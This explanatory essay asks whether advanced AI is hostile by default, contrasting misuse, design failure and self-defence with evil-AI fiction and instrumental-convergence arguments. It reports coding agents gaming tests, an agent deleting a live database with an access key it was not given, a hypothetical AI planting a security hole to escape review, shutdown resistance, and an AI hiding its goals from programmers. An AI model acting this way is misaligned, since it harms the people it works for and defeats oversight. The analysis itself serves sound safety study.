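# Is hostility the default expectation for advanced AI? The evil-AI story compared with misuse, design failure and self-defence

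## What would it mean for an AI to be hostile by default?

Science fiction often depicts advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turning against humanity. Researchers also debate whether this would happen in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing, each suggested that machines could escape human control, and experts still disagree about the risk. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities it would need, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

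An AI is hostile if it acts against people on purpose, whether harm is its aim or only a means to something else. Malice, which is wanting harm for its own sake, is the narrowest form of hostility. An AI that does damage by mistake, or because a user ordered it to, is not hostile, however bad the damage. These terms don't assume that the AI feels anything. An AI has a goal if its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome when circumstances change, and people can check that by observing it.

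Four accounts of where a conflict with AI would come from are in circulation:

- The hostile-AI account predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will act against people unless someone prevents it. In fiction the motive is often hatred or ambition, while in the arguments of some researchers people are simply in the way of whatever else the AI pursues.
- The misuse account locates the danger in the people who give the orders. A capable and obedient AI would let criminals, armies or governments do harm that they could not do alone.
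- The design-failure account traces conflict to faults in how people specify, train and deploy AI systems. Nobody intends the harm, and better engineering is the remedy.
- The self-defence account holds that an AI would turn on people in response to their attempts to shut it down or destroy it. People would then have started the conflict, and their conduct would help decide whether it happens at all.

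### How an assistant is made, and how its aims can go wrong

Most of the argument now concerns language models that companies have turned into assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this process in stages. In pretraining, developers have a model predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. After weeks or months, the developers have a "base model", which can continue almost any text but has not been trained for a particular role.

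In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score (the "reward"), and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. After training, developers wrap the model in software that lets it plan, open files, run commands and call other services. A model with such tools is called an agent, and its mistakes can do damage before a human sees them.

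Developers reward an AI assistant's behaviour and hope that the right aims come with it. Nobody writes those aims down in a form the machine must obey. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues or does and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise in two ways. First, the goal or score that people supply may be a poor stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson even when the score is fine. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

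Reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, belongs with the poor stand-ins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects some old and simple cases, including a boat that circled to pick up bonus items and never finished its race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that the human judge thought the claw had grabbed it. Current coding agents write the expected answers straight into their programs to pass automated tests, or tamper with the tests. This kind of cheating is misaligned, but it need not be hostile, since the boat, for example, was not working against anybody.

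### One deletion, four causes

Suppose a small company gives an AI agent access to its files and cloud storage to handle office chores. One day, the staff find that every backup is gone. The log shows a single delete command sent with the agent's credentials, which could have at least four explanations.

*A person directed it.* An employee with a grudge told the agent to erase the backups, and it did. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in cases of misuse, the AI may work exactly as designed.

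*The agent erred, or people specified its job badly.* It may have mistaken the backup folder for temporary files. Or a manager may have asked it to cut the storage bill as far as possible but forgotten to say that the backups should stay, and the agent followed the instruction literally. Both are design failures, meaning unintended harm caused by how people specified, trained, instructed or deployed a system.

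*People stood in the way of another goal.* The agent was reorganising the company's records. Staff had twice used the backups to undo its changes, and it deleted the backups so that they could not do so again. Here the agent acts against people on purpose, though it would have left the backups alone if nobody had used them. (One thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, which would make cases like this common.)

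*The agent acted out of malice.* It deleted the backups because it wanted to hurt the company, and the deletion served none of its other goals.

The agent is hostile if it deletes the backups out of malice or to stop the staff from interfering, but not if it is obeying the employee or making a mistake. A single deletion can be both hostile and a design failure, because hostility concerns what the behaviour aims at and design failure concerns where it came from. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding system that earns reward for each of its code changes that goes live. It learns to pursue live changes instead of good code. Once it has more permissions and less oversight, it plants a security hole that lets it publish later changes without review. It is then working against its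 overseers because of a careless choice of reward, although nobody intended that result.

Shah and colleagues sort risks a little differently, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural" risks, in which many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI "knew" that it was causing harm its developers did not intend, and they define "knew" by where the reason for an output lies. A reason is *intrinsic* if it lies in the system or its training, so that researchers could in principle find it there, for instance by training a small detector on the model's internal activity. It is *extrinsic* if it lies only in the surroundings. If an assistant jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake. In the office case, the question is whether anything inside the agent represented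 the fact that the folder held the company's only copies.

That test is useful, but it does not identify hostility, since many misaligned AIs are not hostile. The same authors count flattery and biased loan decisions as misalignment, yet their summary diagram gives "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of the whole category. That description is too strong for a model that tells users what they like to hear.

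Sorting the risks this way matters because they have different remedies. A developer can reduce misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous abilities, but it needs better oversight of what the model learns to address misalignment. Ordinary safety testing can prevent many plain mistakes. A remedy for one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow its users' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since some users have terrible goals.

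### Why the outcome does not settle the cause

Something close to the office example happened on April 24, 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a credential problem, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a chunk of storage, which turned out to belong to the live system. The cloud provider, Railway, later said it had restored the data.

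The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced the confession that gave the article its title. The confession is weak evidence of motive, because a language model writes what fits the conversation, and a furious owner asking for an explanation is a strong cue to express remorse. Text that sounds malicious calls for the same caution. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this only as unintended output. A broken rule doesn't prove hostility either. Crane had set explicit safety rules, and in an earlier case, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). An agent can break a rule because it misread the situation, because training taught it to finish tasks regardless of the consequences,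 or because it was working against the person who made the rule.

The circumstances at PocketOS point to error and poor design. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model: one command could erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and the agent's access key had broad permissions. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent gained anything from the loss.

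In the imaginary office, investigators would start with the agent's instructions. A message from the employee with the grudge would be enough to establish misuse. Next they would ask what information the agent had, and read any reasoning it wrote down before it acted. Written reasoning helps, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that models can act on beliefs they never put into words, and that what they write often does not correspond closely to what they do.

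Better evidence comes from changing one thing and running the test again. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this with a test in which a model had resisted shutdown. When the researchers stated plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance vanished. This is evidence that unclear instructions, rather than a drive to survive, caused the resistance.

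Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model acts to please its grader, the program that scores it, by changing what the model believes. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the 60-point gap measures how much more the model's behaviour follows the grader than the leadership. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to the leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap matched the authority each model had been trained to defer to.

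The office agent would need a similar test, in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If it stops deleting files once someone tells it what the folder contains, the deletions were a mistake. If it stops when the manager's request includes the words "keep the backups", the request was probably at fault, although an agent with its own goals might also comply temporarily. If it deletes the backups only when staff use them to undo its work, that suggests it was trying to stop people from interfering. To count as malicious, the agent would have to keep choosing whatever hurts the company even when a harmless option served all its other goals as well or better. That is a demanding standard, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

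This is why real inquiries are slow. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described six days of work on OpenAI's premises to independently understand how the agents had behaved. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models where two of the three work, wants such inquiries to establish whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

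### Three meanings of "default"

"By default" is as ambiguous as "hostile". In its plain sense, it means what to expect if nobody does anything special to prevent hostility. People also use it to mean what to expect with the training, testing and monitoring that companies now apply. Some use it to mean what a careful person should assume before seeing the evidence.

The no-effort default is hard to observe, because no leading company sells an assistant without safety work. Højmark and colleagues came close when they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The default is also hard to define. Learning from human preferences makes an assistant both safer and worth paying for, so a company with no interest in safety would still do some of it. The definition depends, too, on which training is left out. A base model with no post-training continues text, and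 is very different from a model that has had no safety work but has been trained by reinforcement learning to finish tasks.

Shah and colleagues regard the question about present methods as open. At the optimistic end of their range, current oversight methods are largely sufficient; at the pessimistic end, nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities. They therefore make conservative assumptions when deciding whether an advanced AI is aligned, and build some defences as though the model were an untrusted insider. This default is a starting assumption rather than a prediction, just as an electrician treats a wire as live until a meter shows otherwise without expecting most wires to be live. Caution has its own risks, since acting too early can mean useless or harmful measures, but waiting can leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the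 "evidence dilemma".

Much of the argument over hostile AI mixes these senses. One person says that advanced AI will be hostile by default, meaning that training for ability alone would produce hostility. Another replies that today's assistants are helpful and polite, which is a claim about present methods. Both may be right, since the assistants may be polite because of efforts that the first person's scenario leaves out. A third person says to treat every powerful model as hostile until someone shows otherwise, and listeners mistake this precaution for a forecast. Bad behaviour in a model without safety training also does not show how the finished product behaves, and a good reason for caution is not evidence that a model is hostile.

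"Hostile" is ambiguous, as "default" is, because it can mean either malice or harmful indifference. AISafety.info, a site that explains these arguments to newcomers, says in *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* that the worry is about systems that pursue their goals competently, are indifferent to people, and do harm when people get in the way, and that hatred was never the main concern. Sceptics often ask why a machine would hate anybody. They may be right that malice is unlikely, but that doesn't address the argument about indifference.

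## How often does fiction make AI the enemy, and why?

The common claim that fiction nearly always shows AI as evil is wrong, at least for films. Most people do first meet a hostile AI in a film, though. Well-known examples are HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the military network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* series.

### Counting the villains

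The largest count, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, covers more than 24,000 films. A data journalist trained a model to identify AI characters, including robots as well as talking assistants, from Wikipedia plot summaries and classify each as a friend or foe of humanity. By this count, AI appears in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films, after one rise in the 1980s and another from the 2010s. The AI is a villain about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of mainstream films now have a villainous AI.

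These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. A model classified the plots, and the article reports no check of its labels against a human reader's. Some films are hard to label, such as *Terminator 2*, in which one machine protects a boy from another. AI films were also rarer before the 1980s, so the early part of the seventy-year trend rests on fewer cases. Thrillers need an antagonist, and without a baseline count of how often scientists or aliens turn out to be the villain, it is hard to say that writers single AI out. Still, if AI were the enemy in nearly all of these plots, the labelling errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in one direction, to produce a figure of half.

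A much smaller sample gives a similar result. The film database IMDb tags 186 feature films released between 2014 and 2024 with "artificial intelligence". In four of the eleven films that were the most popular of their year, AI threatens or manipulates people. One is *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a peacekeeping program decides that peace requires the end of humanity. In most of the others AI helps people, as the robot TARS does in *Interstellar*. Three of the four films with threatening AI date from 2020 or later, but the sample is too small to show that films have become darker, because swapping a couple of films would erase the pattern.

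Hostile machines are also only one of the things that people fear from AI. Cave and Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity along the way.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
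- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will then stop needing one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them.

Only the last fear requires an AI that acts against people. A perfectly obedient machine could make someone redundant, for example. The scheme sorts themes without counting them, so it doesn't show how common each fear is, but it does show that much of the worry about AI has nothing to do with rebellion.

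The impression that AI is always the villain probably comes from which stories people remember. The American Film Institute ranks HAL 13th among the greatest film villains. Its companion list of heroes includes the reprogrammed Terminator from the second film, but most people think first of the villain from the first film.

### Who starts the fight?

In the famous stories with AI villains, the AI rarely attacks out of plain malice, and its reason often changes between the film, the novel and the sequel.

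In Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. At first, the play is about people misusing the Robots. When human workers in America rise up and smash the Robots, people give the Robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then turn Robots into soldiers. In the English stage version, a newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, and Helena, the factory manager's wife, assumes that their commander ordered the killings.

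Meanwhile Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, has secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more like people. Helena asked for the change because she thought more human Robots would understand people and couldn't hate them, but it has the opposite effect. One of the altered Robots, Radius, refuses to work and says it wants to be master over people. Soon an international Robot organisation orders its members to kill all mankind, spare the factories, and go back to work.

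In Capek's play R.U.R., the besieged managers spend much of the third act arguing about who is to blame for the Robots' revolt. Gall blames his alterations. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number that customers demanded. The builder, Alquist, blames everyone at the company for putting profit and progress first. Capek never settles the argument. The Robots are hostile, and Radius has no regrets afterwards: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." Self-defence is only a minor part of their motive. The factory does destroy faulty Robots in a "stamping mill", but Radius asks to go there rather than take orders.

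HAL's motives differ between versions of the story. In the film of *2001* (1968), HAL reports a fault that the astronauts believe doesn't exist. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It then kills one of them outside the ship and switches off life support for the crew members in hibernation. It tells the survivor, Bowman, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and the film explains little more. Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar* quotes the director, Stanley Kubrick, as explaining that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility.

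Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, gives a different explanation. HAL's job is to report information accurately, but it also has orders to hide the true purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. The strain causes mistakes, the mistakes lead to talk of disconnection, and HAL decides to act. According to the LitCharts study guide to *2001*, HAL might have endured the conflicting orders if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's creator traces its behaviour to the contradiction. The novel blames a space official, Heywood Floyd, for the orders, while the film clears him and blames the White House. The restored HAL later learns that helping a crew escape will probably destroy it, and it helps them anyway.

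So the HAL of the novels is mainly a case of design failure, with self-defence as the last step. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Dennett (2020) considers how a lawyer might defend HAL, including on grounds of insanity, brainwashing or duress. He argues that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, because someone could have put its memory units back. But HAL may not have known that, and Clarke writes that it expected to fall into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". Dennett thinks this might be enough to justify self-defence, and adds that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without it. Neither defence works well for the killing of the sleeping crew members, who had threatened nobody. Clarke's HAL is hostile, but it acts "without rancor" and kills as a means to something else.

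The *Terminator* films give different accounts of why Skynet attacks humanity. In the first (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the defence computer saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. He mentions no attempt to shut it down. Many people remember Skynet as fighting back against such an attempt, but that story comes from *Terminator 2* (1991), in which Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back. Self-defence is less plausible again in *Terminator 3* (2003), because Skynet has already been spreading across the internet disguised as a virus by the time the military gives it a task that would amount to deleting itself.

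Even in the second film, self-defence doesn't explain everything Skynet does. It could stop its operators without starting a nuclear war or hunting down the survivors. There is also a design failure, because the military has taken human decisions out of strategic defence and given the job to a new system that nobody understands. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have erased Skynet from history, but another military AI, Legion, takes its place.

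"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix* (2003), is the clearest self-defence story of the four. It tells how the war before *The Matrix* began. A household robot kills its owner and a mechanic who has come to deactivate it, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The court orders its destruction. After riots, governments try to destroy all robots, and the survivors set up their own country, Zero One, which outcompetes the human economies. It asks to join the United Nations, which refuses. The machines declare war only after human nations blockade Zero One and then attack it with nuclear weapons. After winning, they go beyond self-defence, blowing up the UN headquarters at the signing of the surrender and using people as a power source.

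The short film presents this history as a file from the archive of Zion, the last human city, so the humans' own records put most of the blame on people. In *The Matrix* (1999), however, the human resistance leader, Morpheus, says that nobody knows which side struck first.

The AI in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is malicious in the full sense: a merged military computer kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Two other stories are about people who get what they literally asked for. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots without malice must serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid anything with a risk of injury and use medicine to make people happy about it. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer built to prevent war does so by taking control of the world.

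### Why do writers keep returning to rebellion?

Fiction makes AI the enemy partly because a story needs a conflict, preferably with an opponent whom the hero can face and defeat. A poorly chosen training score that does slow damage across thousands of offices would be hard to film. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the resulting tendency to find a scenario more likely than it is because it makes a good plot. Drama also explains why screen AIs send humanoid robots with guns when a capable attacker could find something more efficient, and why the humans so often win. It doesn't explain why the opponent should be an AI, and helpful AIs serve the plot about as often as villainous ones.

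Writers also had a pattern to follow. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist loses control of the creature he has made, then refuses to build it a mate for fear that their descendants would threaten humanity. As Stat Significant points out, many AI films repeat this story of a creation that rebels against its maker. The story is partly about the maker's guilt, so the idea that people are to blame has been there from the start. The pattern has influenced scientists too. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society bans machinery before the machines can surpass it. Alan Turing cited the book in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control eventually.

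A third explanation is the fear of slave revolts. "Robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour, and the factory manager in Capek's *R.U.R.* dreams of "an aristocracy nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". People who want servants of that kind have a reason to fear them, which may be why Cave and Dihal pair the hope for dominance with the fear of an uprising. This explanation fits *R.U.R.* and "The Second Renaissance" very well but fits Skynet poorly. Skynet and Colossus are both computers that control nuclear weapons, so the Cold War is a simpler explanation for them.

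People also attribute human motives to machines, sometimes on very little evidence. Dennett kept a 1981 newspaper clipping about a robot that had "killed" a repairman in Japan. The man had failed to follow the instructions for shutting down a malfunctioning robot arm, and it pushed him into another machine. Dennett thinks this ordinary industrial accident reached a Philadelphia newspaper only because the public imagined that a robot might have evil intentions. Kubrick told Gelmis that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. The modern argument about indifferent AI does not depend on machines developing emotions. Capek's play gives a reason for the Robots' human motives. Gall makes them more human and they become more hateful, and the manager remarks that "Nobody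 can hate man more than man."

These explanations are hard to test against one another because most of the stories fit two or three of them. But all four are about writers and audiences rather than how AI systems work, so there would probably be plenty of stories about AI rebellion whether real AI were harmless or dangerous. The number of such stories is therefore very weak evidence about the danger.

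### What can a story be evidence of?

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, objected to using these films as evidence. He was addressing people who share his view as well as sceptics. A forecaster should spread probability over many outcomes and admit which details are uncertain, but a novelist has to say what happens next, and so chooses one outcome and adds vivid details. Each detail makes the story more convincing but the whole sequence less likely.

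*Terminator 2*, for example, shows one chain of events and none of the alternatives. A military gives an AI control of its nuclear weapons, the AI becomes self-aware, the operators notice, they try to shut it down, and it responds with a nuclear strike. If, purely for illustration, each of those five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3%.

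Yudkowsky also argues that starting a discussion from a film can skew it, even if nobody involved believes the film is true. People tend to begin with the film's scenario and ask how real AI would differ from Skynet, but they usually adjust too little from their starting point. Possibilities that look nothing like the film may never come up. A vivid film can also stay in memory almost like a historical event, so that people cite it as though it were a precedent. Stat Significant, half in jest, turns the share of villainous AIs into "roughly a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation", although that share measures only what scriptwriters write.

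People can make the same mistake in reverse by dismissing a concern because it sounds like *The Terminator*. The chain of events in *Terminator 2* is improbable, but conflict with AI could come about in many other ways, and the chance that at least one of them happens could be much higher than 3%.

One legitimate use of stories is to challenge a general claim. "With Folded Hands" challenges the belief that a machine is safe as long as it faithfully follows a benevolent instruction. The robots are imaginary, but a reader can check whether their behaviour follows from their instruction, and if it does, the claim is wrong as stated. Dennett similarly uses HAL as a detailed example, not a prediction, to ask what a machine would need in order to be guilty of something. He answers that it would need, among other things, beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, which the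 chess computers of the 1990s did not have.

Stories can also widen the range of futures that people consider, and the philosopher Huw Price has defended science fiction on those grounds. A reasonable test of a story's lesson is whether it still makes sense without the story. The warning against giving an AI sole control of nuclear weapons passes, because the reasons for it don't depend on self-awareness or time travel. The claim that an AI will attack as soon as it becomes self-aware fails, because the films don't explain how self-awareness would lead to an attack, and a system could have an accurate model of itself without any wish to harm people.

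### Does the fiction make people more afraid?

Fiction can change what people believe about AI even when it is poor evidence. Cave and Dihal argue that common ideas about AI can influence how people develop, use and regulate it, even when those ideas have little to do with the real technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has complained that films like *The Terminator* don't match how AI systems are built. News outlets have also illustrated reports of modest technical advances with stills from these films. It seems plausible that the films and the coverage make people more afraid of AI, but the research is mixed.

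Surveys differ on whether people who watch more of this fiction are more fearful. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), Sundar, Waddell and Jung asked older adults which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about real ones. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

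Neither result shows that films changed anyone's mind. People who already like robots may choose to watch more films about them, and people who distrust military technology may be drawn to films that reflect their distrust. Age, politics and interest in technology could also affect both what people watch and what they think. The two studies also measured different attitudes, and someone can be comfortable with household robots but firmly oppose armed ones.

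Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection because the researchers decide who sees what. Young and Carpenter included one in their survey, reminding some respondents of science fiction before asking for their views. The reminder mainly affected people who already consumed a lot of science fiction, strengthening opinions they already held. Mara and Appel (2015) ran a small field experiment, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, in which some visitors read a short story about a humanlike robot before meeting it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than did visitors who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. A sympathetic story can apparently make people more comfortable with a machine, at least briefly.

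These experiments don't directly test whether decades of HAL and Skynet have led people to expect AI to turn against them. A short reminder is likely to affect people less than a lifetime of films, and feeling uneasy near an android is different from believing that AI will attack humanity. A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch *Terminator 2*, a film with a friendly AI or a film with no AI, then ask them several weeks later what they expect from advanced AI. Even that would only measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen dozens.

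If the share of AI films with a villainous AI has stayed near half for seventy years, as the film counts suggest, a darker mix of films could not explain a recent rise in public fear. A larger number of films about AI could still explain it, as could the AI that people now use every day.

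## Why might an AI without malice still come into conflict with people?

The most serious argument for expecting conflict with AI is that people would get in the way of an AI pursuing even a harmless goal, such as making paperclips. The AI would not need to hate people or be self-aware. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the main idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and a later book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and both had given the main steps earlier in shorter pieces.

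### From a harmless goal to a conflict

The argument starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent's intelligence does not fix its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI that is as intelligent as you like and still wants only to dance the Macarena, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that an AI's goals will be random or that training has no influence on them. But if it is true, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it.

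Another possible source of conflict is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate goals would serve a wide range of final ones. Bostrom lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and gaining resources. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then make no more of them. It also has a reason to resist being rewritten to want as few paperclips as possible, because there would then probably be fewer, as Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An AI that calculates digits of pi or looks for cures has the same reasons to resist being switched off or rewritten.

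People then matter to the AI because they occupy land and consume energy that it could use, and because they can switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. Bostrom concluded, with many hedges, that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

A conflict of interests does little harm if one side is too weak to act on it, so the argument also depends on a claim about ability. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Caplan a numbered list of the argument's claims and asked which he denied. The list included orthogonality, instrumental convergence and then rapid capability gain, the claim that AIs might improve very quickly or end up far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with the wrong goals would persuade its programmers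 that it was friendly, and show no sign of the problem until it was almost certain to win. This makes the argument hard to test, because a weak AI would behave the same way whether it was friendly or waiting until it could win.

A person can accept the best-known steps of the argument and still not expect a catastrophe. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted instrumental convergence, but he rejected the claim that AI would gain capability rapidly, and so he rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that no group of humans is automatically nice either, and people live with that. He did think that some AIs might be dangerous, but only because governments would build them that way on purpose, which is the misuse account.

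Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about the remaining steps. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like the current circumstances, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Soares thinks that making such an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as giving it all the right goals, and that researchers are not on track to do either.

### Does an AI need a drive to dominate?

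Some researchers think this argument projects human nature onto machines. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun made that objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because both helped our primate ancestors reproduce. Orangutans are also very intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Intelligence only supplies the means to a goal, and an AI that never went through natural selection has no survival instinct. The psychologist Steven Pinker has likewise suggested that the fear comes from treating AI systems as though they were human.

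The objection that AI has no survival instinct works well against the Skynet story, but less well against instrumental convergence, which predicts self-preservation without such an instinct. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its charger before its battery runs out without being programmed to fear death.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for fetching the coffee therefore includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", which is correct within that toy problem.

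LeCun replied that a robot sent for coffee has no more reason to survive once the coffee arrives. He said a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and could add more safeguards when problems appeared. He also argued that people could physically attack even a superintelligent machine, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power. Zador added that killing people is a risky way to protect a coffee delivery because they would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

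The point about the coffee works for tasks with a clear end, but an AI told to make as much money as possible never finishes. On safeguards, both LeCun and Russell cited Facebook, which at first used clicks to choose what people saw and later stopped. LeCun saw this as evidence that companies correct their mistakes, while Russell saw it as evidence that competent people put the wrong goal into a very powerful system. Both readings are fair, but Facebook's software could not resist the correction, and the argument is about systems that might. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also warns that penalising power-seeking when developers notice it could encourage a system to seek power discreetly, because power-seeking often brings results that developers reward.

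Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk. By this stage, the disagreement was mostly about how likely people are to get the goals wrong and had little to do with instincts.

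In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that people don't work that way, because someone who goes to get you a coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. Such a system would put its own survival ahead of the tasks people gave it.

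Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Hinton's argument requires only an AI that avoids being switched off while it has a job to finish. Mitchell's reply is a stronger objection. People fetch coffee peacefully because they also want many other things, including not to hurt anyone, and because conquering the world to get coffee would take far too much effort. Whether an AI would have similar restraints depends on its goals and abilities. Russell's toy robot lacks them because he didn't include them in the example.

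### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that everyone had missed the real question, which was how probable it is, given what people believe about an AI's likely goals, that seeking power is the best plan or that an AI learns to do it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) had tried to answer the first part with a proof.

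A small example shows how the proof works. An AI can either be shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running it can go on to any one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and stay there. We don't know what the AI values, so we assign each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, a random value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best. An AI that always chooses the best outcome will therefore avoid shutdown three times in four, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. If it could reach 999 outcomes by continuing to run, it would avoid shutdown 99.9% of the time.

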